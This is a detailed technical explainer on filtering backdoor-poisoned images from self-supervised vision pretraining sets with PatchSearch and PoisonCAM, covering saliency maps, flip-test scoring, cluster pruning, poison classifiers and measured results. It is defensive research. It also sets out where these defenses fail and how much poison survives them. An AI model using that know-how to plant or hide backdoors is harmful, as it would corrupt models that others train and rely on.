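The defense model computes an embedding for each masked copy and assigns it to the nearest cluster. Let $\eta_j$ be the cluster of copy $j$ and $d_j$ its distance to that cluster's center. Most squares miss the trigger, so most copies should stay together in one cluster, called $\eta^*$. Each mask then gets an outlier score:

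$$a_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \eta_j \neq \eta^* \\[4pt] \dfrac{d_j - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} & \text{if } \eta_j = \eta^* \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances among the 256 copies. A mask that changes the cluster gets a score of 1. Any other mask gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how far the copy is from the center, so masks that hide only some of the trigger get partial credit.

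The attention map assigns each pixel $p$ the average score of the masks that covered it:

$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_{j} m_j(p)\,a_j}{\sum_{j} m_j(p)}$$

where $m_j(p)$ is 1 if mask $j$ covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. The candidate patch is the 60×60 window with the largest total attention.

In a toy example, an image is a strip of five cells, A to E, with the trigger in B. Each of five masks covers two neighboring cells, and the last mask wraps around to cover E and A.

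| Cells covered | Cluster | Distance to center | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 31 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B, C | 31 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C, D | 7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D, E | 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E, A | 7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Cluster 7 is the most common, so the first two masks score 1. The distances run from 0.4 to 0.9, so the fourth mask scores (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. Two masks cover each cell, and their scores average 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C, 0.1 for D and 0.3 for E. The map therefore peaks at B, where the trigger is. A and C score fairly high only because each shared one mask with B. With more masks in more varied positions, these accidental effects would shrink.

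A 60-pixel square mask completely covers a 50-pixel trigger in only 121 of 50,176 possible positions, so on average fewer than one of the 256 masks hides the whole trigger. About 14 hide at least half of it. PoisonCAM therefore depends on the trigger losing much of its effect when it is partly hidden.

The two-channel example also shows why PoisonCAM has trouble with mixed clusters. In the half-clean cluster, centered at (0.5, 1), hiding the trigger moves the image's embedding from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is as far from the center as before. Hiding the fur moves it to (1, 0), more than twice as far away. So PoisonCAM, too, would highlight the fur. Replacing gradients with masks can fix a poor heatmap, but it doesn't help when more of the cluster's images contain the dog than the trigger.

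### Mask type, number and size

Qian and colleagues tested three design choices, each with Rottweiler as the only target category and a poison rate of 0.5%. They measured the catch rate and intersection over union (IoU). The catch rate is the share of the trigger's area that falls inside the retrieved patch. IoU is the area the patch and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover together.

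Solid square masks had a higher catch rate and IoU than two patterns made of small blocks, a checkerboard and one with a random half of the blocks blacked out. Solid squares also caught almost all of the trigger area in the top 20 to top 100 patches and led to the most precise poison classifier. The patterned masks did worse even though they break up the trigger and leave much of the underlying picture visible.

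Adding masks at first improved both measures and the poison classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned images the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The gains then leveled off while the time per image kept rising. The final setting was 256 masks.

Qian and colleagues tried window sizes $w$ from 40 to 80 pixels. IoU fell sharply as $w$ grew, partly because a window larger than the trigger has to include background, which limits IoU to at most 0.69 at 60 pixels and 0.39 at 80. The catch rate and the classifier's precision rose and then fell. They chose 60 from these results, which a defender without access to the trigger could not do. In principle, the defender could choose $w$ with Tejankar and colleagues' rule, since PoisonCAM also produces poison scores.

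### The cost of 256 forward passes

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass per image and a backward pass through the last part of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues describe methods that cover up parts of the image as at least ten times slower. PoisonCAM, which is one of those methods, runs 256 forward passes per image, or about 2 million for the 8,000 images that the search scores.

But the map accounts for only a small part of PatchSearch's computation. To score a candidate patch, the flip test pastes it on 1,000 images and runs a forward pass on each. PatchSearch thus uses about 1,000 passes per image in total, and PoisonCAM about 1,260. By this count, the masks add about a quarter to the search's computation, which is modest next to the computation needed to pretrain two encoders.

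PoisonCAM's masks add proportionally more passes if the defender uses a smaller flip test. Tejankar and colleagues got the same top-20 accuracy with 316 images as with 1,000 on the two categories they tried. With 316 images, the masks would increase the number of passes by about 80%.

### How reliably saliency maps find triggers

The best measurements of whether saliency maps find triggers come from classifiers trained with labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) covered the hottest point of each triggered image's saliency map with a black square the same size as the trigger, 30 pixels wide. If the map had found the trigger, the square should have disabled it. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered images from one chosen category that the classifier puts in the target category. They used Grad-CAM and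 a related gradient method for the convolutional networks, and GradRollout, a method based on attention weights, for the transformers.

| Network | Type | ASR before blocking (%) | ASR after blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.8 | 37.2 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 38.4 | 14.4 |
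| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9 | 31.0 |

Blocking the hottest region had almost no effect on attacks against the convolutional networks, where the experimenters report that this region did not include the trigger even when the attack succeeded. For the transformers, blocking it stopped between 62% and 73% of the attacks that had succeeded.

The transformers' apparent advantage could come from their architecture or from the saliency method, because the two types of network were tested with different methods. The attack was also unusual. Its poisoned images contain subtle changes that make the network process them as if they showed the trigger, but the trigger itself does not appear in them, so the networks had never seen it during training. The study is also not fully independent of PatchSearch, since Tejankar and Pirsiavash worked on both.

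Other results show that Grad-CAM can find triggers in convolutional networks. Doan and colleagues attacked four networks by putting visible triggers on mislabeled images, which made up 10% of the training data. Removing the hottest region of the heatmap and repairing the image cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0.25% or less. Chou and colleagues placed two adversarial patches (patterns designed to fool an ordinary classifier) on the same image, and their masks captured both 97.4% of the time. In an example from *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the heatmap for the target label also falls on the trigger.

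The strength of the trigger plausibly explains some of these differences, but not all of them. Grad-CAM worked well where the trigger almost completely determined the output, and failed in Subramanya and colleagues' convolutional networks, where the attack succeeded 35% to 55% of the time. PatchSearch partly fits this pattern, since it did well with a strongly backdoored BYOL ResNet-18 and badly with a weakly backdoored MoCo-v2 one. However, Qian and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps from strongly backdoored ViT-B encoders in which the heat is scattered away from the trigger, while PoisonCAM's maps of the same images are centered on it. These are selected examples, but they fit the poor results Qian and colleagues got when they reran PatchSearch.

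The heatmap's resolution probably matters too. Chou and colleagues detected 99% of attacks on a face-recognition network, but only 85% on a road-sign detector. They suspect that the second network's coarser heatmap, 12×12 instead of 16×16, let harmless regions into the mask. A ResNet-18 has an even coarser heatmap.

More recent results are similarly mixed, and few of them measure location. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), sample heatmaps from backdoored classifiers are sometimes concentrated around the injected patches and sometimes dispersed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) finds that gradient-based maps of backdoored networks often look abnormal around the trigger, but the project used the maps to detect backdoored networks, which does not require finding the trigger's exact position. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025)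 presents an attack where the backdoored model's Grad-CAM map looks the same as a clean model's.

An attacker limited to a small patch may find it hard to hide the patch from Grad-CAM. Chou and colleagues tried to move the heatmap's highlighted region elsewhere by changing only the pixels of an adversarial patch, but the region stayed near the patch. They could make the highlighting fainter, but the patch then fooled the classifier less often. They also had full access to the network, whereas the attacker in Saha and colleagues' scenario has to choose the trigger before the defense model exists.

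## Scoring patches and searching the suspicious clusters

PatchSearch checks whether a candidate patch is a trigger by pasting it on other images (the flip test), because a saliency map cannot distinguish a trigger from a piece of fur. It uses the resulting poison scores to rank images and choose which clusters to examine further.

### How the flip test works

Let $C(x)$ be the cluster of image $x$, $t$ the candidate patch cut from $x$, and $z \oplus t$ another image $z$ with the patch pasted on it. The flip set $F$ holds about 1,000 training images. The poison score is the number of images in $F$ that start outside $x$'s cluster and end up inside it:

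$$P(x) = \bigl|\{\,z \in F : C(z) \neq C(x)\ \text{ and }\ C(z \oplus t) = C(x)\,\}\bigr|$$

Tejankar and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with three images from three clusters. After the patch is pasted onto them, two move to the source image's cluster and the third stays in its own, so the score is 2. An image that moves to any other cluster adds nothing to the score. Chou and colleagues use the same rule in SentiNet.

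The flip set consists of the images closest to the cluster centers, which makes a high score hard to get. The border between two clusters runs halfway between their centers. If two centers are 10 units apart, an image at its own center has to move more than 5 units toward the other to change cluster. An image already 4.5 units along the way needs to move only slightly more than 0.5, and many harmless patches could shift it that far. With 1,000 clusters and 1,000 flip images, there is about one image per cluster, so a patch that scores 400 has pulled in images from roughly 400 different clusters.

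The defender has no images known to be clean, so the flip set may include poisoned ones. If the target category fills about ten clusters, at most ten or so of the 1,000 central images would carry the trigger. Those images might already be in the source image's cluster, or might respond oddly to a second trigger, but they can change a patch's score by only about ten. The method also tests every patch on the same flip set, so the effect on the ranking should be small.

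An ordinary patch usually scores low because most of the other image remains visible. A 60×60 patch covers about 7% of a 224×224 image, and Chou and colleagues observe that small harmless objects typically cannot override a network's prediction. A wheel pasted on a picture of a teapot may change the embedding slightly, but to raise the patch's score it has to move the embedding into one particular cluster out of 1,000. The trigger can do this because the defense model learned to give it more weight than the rest of the picture.

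### How many flip images are enough

Tejankar and colleagues varied the size of the flip set for two target categories, using ViT-B encoders and a poison rate of 0.5%. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images among the 20 highest-scoring images.

| Target category | 10 images | 32 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 5 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Rottweiler | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

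Small flip sets do badly partly because their scores are coarse. With ten images, a score can take only 11 values, and the search has to use these to rank about 8,000 patches. Suppose the trigger flips 30% of images and an ordinary patch flips 10%. With ten images, the trigger scores 3 on average, but about 7% of ordinary patches would also score 3 or more by chance, which is around 560 patches for 20 places. With 316 images, the trigger averages 95, while the ordinary patch averages 32 with a standard deviation of about 5, so chance alone would almost never reverse their order.

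"Ambulance" needs more flip images than "Rottweiler", as expected from its weaker backdoor. A likely reason four clean images were left in the top 20 for "ambulance" is that the search had scored too few strong triggers to fill the list, since the same setup reached 100% when it examined more training images. Random error in the scores is probably not the cause, because 316 flip images did as well as 1,000.

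### Searching in rounds

PatchSearch avoids scoring every image by dropping the least suspicious clusters after each round of scoring. Its inputs are the number of clusters $l$ (default 1,000), the number of samples per cluster $s$ (default 2), the fraction $r$ of clusters to drop in each round (default 0.25), and the number of top images $k$ to return (default 20).

1. Put all $l$ clusters on the active list.
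2. Draw $s$ random images from each active cluster.
3. For each drawn image, locate its candidate patch, run the flip test and record the poison score.
4. Give each active cluster the highest poison score found among its images.
5. Remove the fraction $r$ of active clusters with the lowest scores.
6. If any clusters remain active, return to step 2.
7. Rank all the scored images, including those from dropped clusters, and return the top $k$.

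The first round scores 2,000 images, the second 1,500, the third 1,125, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

$$s\,l\,\bigl(1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\bigr) = \frac{s\,l}{r} = \frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{0.25} = 8{,}000$$

The search scores about 6% of the 127,000 training images. With 1,000 flip images for each, this takes about 8 million forward passes, compared with 127 million for scoring the whole set. If search time grew in proportion, the 1.5 hours that Tejankar and colleagues report for ViT-B would become about 24 hours, longer than the 16 hours needed to pretrain the defense model.

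The search takes about 24 rounds to go from 1,000 clusters to none. It scores about 48 images from a cluster that lasts to the end, but only two from one dropped in the first round. After ten rounds, just 56 clusters are left and the search has done 94% of its scoring.

### The chance of losing a poisoned cluster

This procedure can fail if the first images sampled from a poisoned cluster happen to be clean. If a share $q$ of the cluster's images carry the trigger, two random samples are both clean with probability $(1-q)^2$. This probability is 25% when half the images are poisoned and 81% when 10% are.

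Two clean samples do not doom the cluster, however. It then looks like any clean cluster, and the search drops only a quarter of the clusters per round. If the cluster survives, it gets new samples in the next round. Let $a = (1-q)^s$ be the chance that one round turns up no trigger. Adding up the chances over all rounds gives the probability that the search drops the cluster before finding a single trigger in it:

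$$\frac{r\,a}{1-(1-r)\,a}$$

This is a simplified calculation. It assumes that every trigger the search finds outscores the clean patches, that a cluster keeps its best score from round to round, and that the cluster does not run out of images. The results for $r = 0.25$ are:

| Share of images with the trigger | First two samples both clean | Cluster lost, $s = 2$ | Cluster lost, $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
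| 5% | 90% | 70% | 27% |
| 10% | 81% | 52% | 12% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

In practice, $q$ should be the share of images from which the search extracts a working trigger. If half of a cluster is poisoned but the saliency map finds the trigger in only a fifth of those images, $q$ is 10%.

The search is also less likely to lose every poisoned cluster when there are more of them. At an effective share of 10% and two samples per round, it loses a given cluster about half the time. If there are five such clusters and the search loses them independently, it loses all five about 4% of the time.

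### Clusters, samples and pruning rates

Tejankar and colleagues tested many combinations of settings with "ambulance" as the target. Each cell below shows the percentage of poisoned images in the top 20, followed in parentheses by the percentage of the training set that the search scored.

| Clusters | Samples per cluster | Drop 90% | Drop 52% | Drop 30% | Drop 25% | Drop 17% | Drop 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
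| 100 | 2 | 0 (0.18) | 0 (0.31) | 0 (0.54) | 0 (0.70) | 0 (0.97) | 0 (1.60) |
| 100 | 4 | 0 (0.35) | 0 (0.62) | 0 (1.07) | 0 (1.30) | 80 (1.94) | 90 (3.21) |
| 100 | 8 | 0 (0.70) | 0 (1.24) | 0 (2.14) | 0 (2.60) | 0 (3.87) | 100 (6.42) |
| 100 | 10 | 10 (0.88) | 75 (1.55) | 95 (2.68) | 100 (3.30) | 100 (4.84) | 100 (8.02) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20 (1.8) | 45 (3.0) | 75 (5.3) | 80 (6.4) | 100 (9.4) | 100 (16.0) |
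| 1,000 | 4 | 65 (3.5) | 100 (6.1) | 100 (10.6) | 95 (12.7) | 100 (18.6) | 100 (30.9) |
| 1,000 | 8 | 100 (7.0) | 100 (12.2) | 100 (21.0) | 100 (25.0) | 100 (35.4) | 100 (52.3) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 (8.8) | 100 (15.2) | 100 (26.1) | 100 (30.8) | 100 (42.4) | 100 (59.3) |

With 100 clusters and two samples per cluster, the search found nothing at any pruning rate. If all the ambulances had landed in one cluster of average size, about half of its images would have carried the trigger, and the search should have discarded that cluster only 8% of the time at the default pruning rate. The effective share must have been much lower. The ambulances may have been spread over several clusters along with other vehicles, and the saliency maps may have missed many triggers. Some triggers they did find may also have scored too low, since the backdoor for this category was fairly weak.

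An effective share of around 10% would roughly fit the results at the default pruning rate. The search would then lose the cluster about half the time with two samples and about an eighth of the time with ten. The number of samples also limits how many triggers can reach the top 20. If a cluster survived all 16 or so rounds, about 32 of its images would be scored at $s = 2$, and only three would yield a working trigger. At $s = 10$, about 160 would be scored and 16 would yield one, nearly enough to fill the list.

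Luck clearly affected the results too. With 100 clusters and a 17% pruning rate, four samples per cluster gave 80% accuracy, while eight gave 0% despite scoring twice as many images. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with each cell coming from a single run with 20 top images. When the poisoned images are in only one or two clusters, one unlucky draw can remove nearly all of them from the search.

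The results with 1,000 clusters rise more gradually, from 20% to 45%, 75%, 80% and then 100% as the two-sample search scores more images. This makes sense if the poisoned images occupy several clusters, because a search that misses one cluster would lose some triggers but could still find others. Smaller clusters may also contain a higher share of poisoned images, which would make each cluster harder to miss.

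Tejankar and colleagues conclude that scoring more than 6% of the training set generally works well. With 1,000 clusters, 20 of the settings scored at least that much. Eighteen of them gave a perfect top 20, and the other two gave 80% and 95%. The threshold is only a rule of thumb because it comes from one target category. Scoring fewer images can also work, since 100 clusters with ten samples each gave 100% after scoring 3.3% of the images. That setting takes about half as much computation as the default and did better on this category, but it is risky because settings in the rows above it failed, and a defender, who cannot see the top-20 accuracy, would not know that the search had failed.

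The amount of scoring shown in the table mostly follows the formula $sl/r$, except in the most thorough searches. For 1,000 clusters, ten samples and a 10% pruning rate, the formula gives 100,000 images, or 79% of the set, but the search scored only 59.3%, probably because clusters ran out of images. The clusters that stay in the search longest would need about 660 images each, and the average cluster has 127.

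### How PoisonCAM scores patches and clusters

Qian and colleagues say their search follows PatchSearch, but the search they describe differs in two ways. PoisonCAM scores each cluster by the sum of its sampled images' scores instead of the highest score. It also counts every flip image that changes cluster, regardless of which cluster it moves to. Their experiments compare the complete methods and do not test either change on its own, so the likely effects below are inferences.

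Summing should help when most images in a poisoned cluster have the trigger. For example, if two samples from a poisoned cluster score 350 and 340, and two from a clean cluster score 400 and 5, the clean cluster ranks higher by maximum because of one unusual patch, but the poisoned one ranks higher by sum, 690 to 405. Summing can hurt when only some of the images in a poisoned cluster have the trigger. A poisoned cluster with scores of 150 and 10 has a higher maximum than a clean one with 120 and 130, but a lower sum. With two samples per cluster and only the bottom quarter of clusters at risk of elimination in each round, the choice between sum and maximum probably matters less than how well the search locates the triggers.

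Counting any change of cluster could matter more. The target category may fill ten clusters, and a trigger cut from an image in one of them may move other images into the remaining nine. PatchSearch doesn't count those moves. Counting all cluster changes could also detect a trigger that mostly causes errors outside the target category, as the Rottweiler trigger did for MSF.

The broader count also includes images that change cluster only because the patch hides something important. SentiNet's random-noise test controls for this, but PoisonCAM's poison score has no equivalent. The invented numbers below illustrate both effects.

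| Patch | Images moved into the source cluster | Images moved elsewhere | PatchSearch score | PoisonCAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that sends images to one cluster | 300 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Trigger that sends images to several clusters | 60 | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Clean patch that hides objects | 80 | 250 | 80 | 330 |

PatchSearch easily separates the first trigger from the clean patch but ranks the second trigger below the clean patch. PoisonCAM ranks both triggers above the clean patch, but by a much narrower margin. Using images near cluster centers in the flip set is especially important under PoisonCAM's rule, because an image near a cluster border could change clusters when almost anything covers part of it.

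### Why ranking every image is not enough

A defender with enough computing time could skip the rounds, score the whole training set and remove the top-ranked images. Tejankar and colleagues tried ranking the full set for "Rottweiler" and "ambulance", with both BYOL and MoCo-v3 as defense models. In some cases, catching most of the poisoned images this way meant very low precision (the share of removed images that are poisoned), so the problem remains even when every cluster is searched.

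Finding triggers by score is difficult partly because some clean patches score very high. Tejankar and colleagues measured this with a BYOL encoder trained on clean data, where no patch could be a planted trigger. They scored every training image and recorded the highest-scoring patch in each category. For the five categories they show, the highest scores were 690 for "chime", 356 for "meerkat", 246 for "Shih Tzu", 190 for "bannister" and 170 for "papillon". These are the extremes of categories with about 1,300 images each, so they are a poor guide to how a typical clean patch scores. Still, they show that an ordinary image can contain a patch that moves hundreds of other images into its cluster.

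*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the data, triggers cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features. One of its examples is a tennis ball, which can work as a trigger on ImageNet classifiers even though nobody planted it. The flip test measures how strongly a patch affects cluster assignments, so both a tennis ball and an attacker's patch can score high. PatchSearch relies on the planted trigger usually having a stronger and more consistent effect.

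Some poisoned images score low. If the saliency map highlights the dog instead of the trigger, the flip test uses a patch of the dog, and the image scores about the same as a clean picture of a Rottweiler. Running the flip test on more images doesn't help, because the trigger isn't in the patch. To catch these poisoned images, the defender has to go far down the ranking and remove many clean images too.

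Poisoned images are also so rare that even a small error rate among clean images lowers precision sharply. Suppose the defender sets the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the 650 poisoned images, and 5% of the clean images also score above it. The defender then removes 585 poisoned images and about 6,300 clean ones, for a precision of 8.5%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 585 poisoned images, the defender would need fewer than 0.5% of clean images to score above the threshold.

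Most of these problems don't affect the very top of the ranking, which only has to contain 20 strong triggers. PatchSearch therefore uses the top 20 patches to train a classifier to recognize the trigger, then searches the whole training set with it, rather than removing images based on their scores alone.

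## Training a poison classifier, removing images and retraining

The poison classifier is a small network that detects whether an image contains the trigger. It needs no saliency map, so it can catch poisoned images whose maps highlighted the dog instead of the trigger. It also covers the roughly 119,000 images that the search never scored.

### Building a training set from twenty patches

Tejankar and colleagues make the training examples from the suspect set. To create an example with label 1, "poisoned", the program picks one of the twenty patches at random, resizes it to between 20 and 80 pixels wide, and pastes it at a random position on a training image. Unaltered training images get label 0, "clean". The same image, such as a photo of a teapot, can therefore appear with either label, and the two versions differ only in the patch.

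Random sizes and positions stop the network from relying on scale or location. Using several patches also helps because a 60-pixel window around a 50-pixel trigger includes some background, which differs across the twenty windows while the trigger stays the same. The network could still learn to detect the sharp edges of any pasted square, but this would do little harm in these experiments because the attacker's trigger is also a pasted square.

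In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning (Supplementary Material)*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues describe the classifier as a ResNet-18 with one block per stage instead of two. They train it for at most 2,000 steps of 32 images, or 64,000 examples in total. This is about half the number of images in ImageNet-100, so the training leaves out many of the images the network later classifies.

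### Poisoned images with the wrong label

The label-0 examples come from the suspect set, so they include poisoned images that the search has not found. If the program used every image once with each label, about 127,000 examples with a pasted patch would have label 1, and 650 images with the attacker's trigger would have label 0. These wrong labels are few, but they are on the images the classifier has to detect, and a network that trained for long enough could memorize those images as clean.

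Tejankar and colleagues use several measures against wrong labels. One is to leave the top 10% of images by poison score out of the classifier's training data. The search scores only about 6% of the set, so this presumably means 10% of the scored images, or about 800. With a BYOL defense model, 84 of the 100 highest-scoring images were poisoned. The exclusion would therefore remove at least 84 wrong labels, but it could leave as many as 566.

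Strong augmentation, borrowed from MoCo-v2, changes each image every time the network sees it, which makes individual images harder to memorize. Early stopping works because networks tend to learn a consistent pattern before they memorize the exceptions. To decide when to stop, the defender needs validation images with reliable labels, and has none. The program builds a substitute from the 20 highest-scoring images, with label 1, and the 20 lowest-scoring ones, with label 0, and keeps all 40 out of training. Every 20 steps it computes the F1 score on them:

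$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of poisoned images that the classifier flags. If it flags 18 of the top 20 and 2 of the bottom 20, precision and recall are both 90%, and F1 is 0.90. Training ends when F1 has not changed for ten checks, or 200 steps.

Finally, the program trains five classifiers and averages their predictions, so one poor run has less influence. Tejankar and colleagues do not report results with each measure removed in turn, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

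### When the twenty patches are wrong

If the patches come from clean images, the classifier learns to find whatever those patches show. A classifier that has never learned the trigger could still get a high F1 on the substitute validation set, because the label-1 images in that set are the source of the wrong patches. When only half the patches are wrong, as with the MoCo-v2 defense model, the classifier would probably learn the trigger along with about ten unrelated things.

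*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports a failure that may have this cause. Its poisoned images place a picture of the target category beside an unrelated picture carrying the trigger. Against this attack on MoCo, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images, about 30% of the training set, and caught 46.3% of the poisoned ones, compared with about 30% if it had removed the same number at random. After filtering, the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time on MoCo and 77.1% on SimSiam, a method similar to BYOL. The paper does not report how many of the top 20 patches contained the trigger, so the classifier could also have caused the failure.

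A defender can guard against the worst failures by looking at the twenty patches before training on them. If the search worked, nearly all of them show the same colored grid. Unrelated patches, such as bits of fur, railings and wheels, suggest that the search failed or that the set is clean.

### How many patches to use

Longer lists contain a larger share of patches from clean images. Tejankar and colleagues found that with a BYOL defense model, all of the top 10 patches and 93.8% of the top 50 came from poisoned images. For ViT-B at a poison rate of 0.5%, the figures were 100% and 87.6%. On average, a list of 20 contained at most one patch from a clean image, while a list of 50 contained three to six. The researchers conclude that any number up to 20 is a good choice.

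That conclusion rests on the purity of the list, since Qian and colleagues do not report training a classifier for each length. They warn that the classifier needs varied examples of the trigger, and a list of only five patches offers less variety. It also shrinks the substitute validation set to ten images. A longer list is less risky if it stays pure. In their tests of PoisonCAM on Rottweiler, recall stayed near 100% at every list length they tried.

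### Missed poisoned images and lost clean ones

The table compares four results on ImageNet-100, each with about 650 poisoned images. The "original" rows come from Tejankar and colleagues, the "rerun" row from Qian and colleagues, and the "Noisy Alignment" row from the failed defense described above. The last two columns are calculated from the reported recall and number of images removed.

| Experiment | Recall (%) | Images removed | Poisoned images missed | Clean images lost |
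|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, original | 98.0 | 1,115 | 13 | 478 |
| ViT-B, original | 98.8 | 1,567 | 8 | 925 |
| ViT-B, rerun | 84.4 | 12,808 | 101 | 12,259 |
| MoCo, Noisy Alignment | 46.3 | 38,710 | 349 | 38,409 |

The reported precision was 58.8%, 48.3%, 5.4% and 0.8%, respectively. Dividing the average counts in the table gives slightly lower values for the BYOL and ViT-B experiments, because the reported figures are averages of the precision in ten separate runs.

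In Saha and colleagues' MoCo-v2 experiments, the attack almost vanished at a poison rate of 0.05%, or about 64 images. If those results are a guide, eight remaining poisoned images are far too few to matter, but the 101 left in the rerun, about 0.09% of the smaller, filtered set, are above that level. The attack works better on BYOL and ViT-B than on MoCo-v2, so it may need fewer poisoned images to succeed against them, and 64 is not a safe limit for every encoder.

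The number of poisoned images left after filtering averaged 101, but it probably varied widely between target categories. If recall were 99% for eight categories, it would have to be about 26% for the other two to average 84.4%, which would leave some 480 poisoned images in each of those two sets. ASR in the rerun was similarly uneven. After filtering and retraining, it was still 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship", but at most 3.5% for the other eight.

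Because the set contains so few poisoned images, accepting false alarms in exchange for higher recall makes sense. If a stricter classifier had kept 800 of the 925 clean images lost in the original ViT-B experiment, or 0.6% of the training set, but its recall had fallen to 90%, 65 poisoned images would have remained. That is about as many as Saha and colleagues used in their weakest attack. In the actual experiment, the final model scored 70.2% on clean images, compared with 70.6% for the backdoored model.

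Removing clean images noticeably lowers accuracy when many of them are lost. In the rerun, the filter removed about 10% of the set, and accuracy on clean images fell from 69.3% to 66.9%. That is a large drop for a defense that also left the backdoor partly working in two categories.

Removing poisoned images can also harm the model when the losses fall on one category, because each image contains a real example of that category as well as the trigger. At a poison rate of 1.0%, every training image of the target category carries the trigger, and Tejankar and colleagues' filter removed 99% of them. The final ViT-B then misclassified an average of 43.4 clean validation images as the target category, compared with 18.5 for a model trained on unpoisoned data. With the trigger added, the count was 76.0. Much of that count may therefore come from a lack of training images of the category rather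 than from a surviving backdoor. The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by only 0.4 points.

### Filtering a set that was never poisoned

A defender who does not know whether a set is poisoned may filter a clean one. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean set with ViT-B, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2% on ordinary validation images and from 64.6% to 63.2% on images with a trigger pasted on them.

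The filter discarded several times as many clean images from the clean set as from the poisoned set, probably because a clean set has no trigger for the twenty patches to share. The patches are ordinary ones that moved the most images between clusters, and a classifier trained on such a mixture would flag anything similar.

The number of flagged images is therefore a rough warning sign. The successful runs at a poison rate of 0.5% removed between 1,100 and 1,600 images on average, while the clean set lost 6,000 and the troubled runs lost many more. The defender cannot tell from a high count whether the set is clean or the search has missed a real trigger. Inspecting the twenty patches may not answer this either, because unrelated patches are consistent with both explanations.

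### Retraining and its cost

After removing the flagged images, the defender pretrains the final model from scratch. This model can use any architecture or method, and it can be trained with i-CutMix, which the defense model does not use. Fine-tuning the defense model instead would take less compute, but it would probably leave part of the backdoor in place.

The 1.5-hour ViT-B search ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Tejankar and colleagues do not clearly state which hardware the 16-hour pretraining run used, but elsewhere they mention training these models on eight A100s, which are faster cards. If that run used eight A100s, it took 128 card-hours, compared with 6 for the search.

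The second pretraining run adds the most compute, roughly doubling what an undefended model needs. Stopping the defense model's training early would save some of this compute. A defender who trains several encoders on the same data needs to train the defense model and run the search only once, because every encoder can use the filtered set.

### Larger datasets

The published tests all use small datasets. Besides ImageNet-100, Tejankar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and found they could skip the classifier there. Qian and colleagues added STL-10, with 5,000 labeled training images. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), which studies attackers who choose which images to poison without using labels, also tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100. The defense worked, leaving an ASR of 1.7% to 2.4%.

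No one seems to have published a run of PatchSearch or PoisonCAM on a set larger than ImageNet-100. The natural next step would be the full ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images. Saha and colleagues attacked it without testing PatchSearch, and Tejankar and colleagues used it only to compare two pretraining methods.

Real pretraining sets can be far larger. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 142 million images for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and 5.85 billion image-text pairs for LAION, a dataset collected from the web. The DINOv2 set is about 1,100 times the size of ImageNet-100.

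A rough calculation suggests that the search and the retraining would both scale badly to a set of 142 million images. Keeping the present average cluster size would require about 1.1 million clusters. If search time grew in proportion to the number of clusters, the search would take about 70 days on the same four cards, up from 1.5 hours. The defender could add more cards, but would also have to repeat the pretraining run.

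The classifier might work better. If it wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean images, as in the original ViT-B experiment, it would discard about a million images. Precision would be below 0.1% if the attacker had planted only 650 images, but the defender would still keep more than 99% of the data. Finding twenty good patches to train the classifier on would be harder, because the poisoned images would be a thousand times rarer than in any published test.

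## Measured results, a conflicting replication and other remedies

The main tests of PatchSearch use ten attacks on ImageNet-100, each with its own target category and trigger. Tejankar and colleagues took these category-trigger pairs from Saha and colleagues. To evaluate each encoder, they fitted a linear classifier on clean labels for 1% of the training set, about 1,270 images. They repeated this step five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

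Averaging the five runs reduces the effect of which images happen to get labels, but it does not show how much the results would change with newly pretrained encoders. In the table, "filtered" means the final model.

| Encoder and poison rate | Patched accuracy, clean model (%) | Patched accuracy, backdoored (%) | Patched accuracy, filtered (%) | ASR, backdoored (%) | ASR, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
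| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 64.6 | 46.9 | 64.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1.0% | 64.7 | 37.7 | 63.7 | 51.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 60.6 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2, 0.5% | 46.5 | 40.9 | 46.3 | 14.2 | 0.8 |

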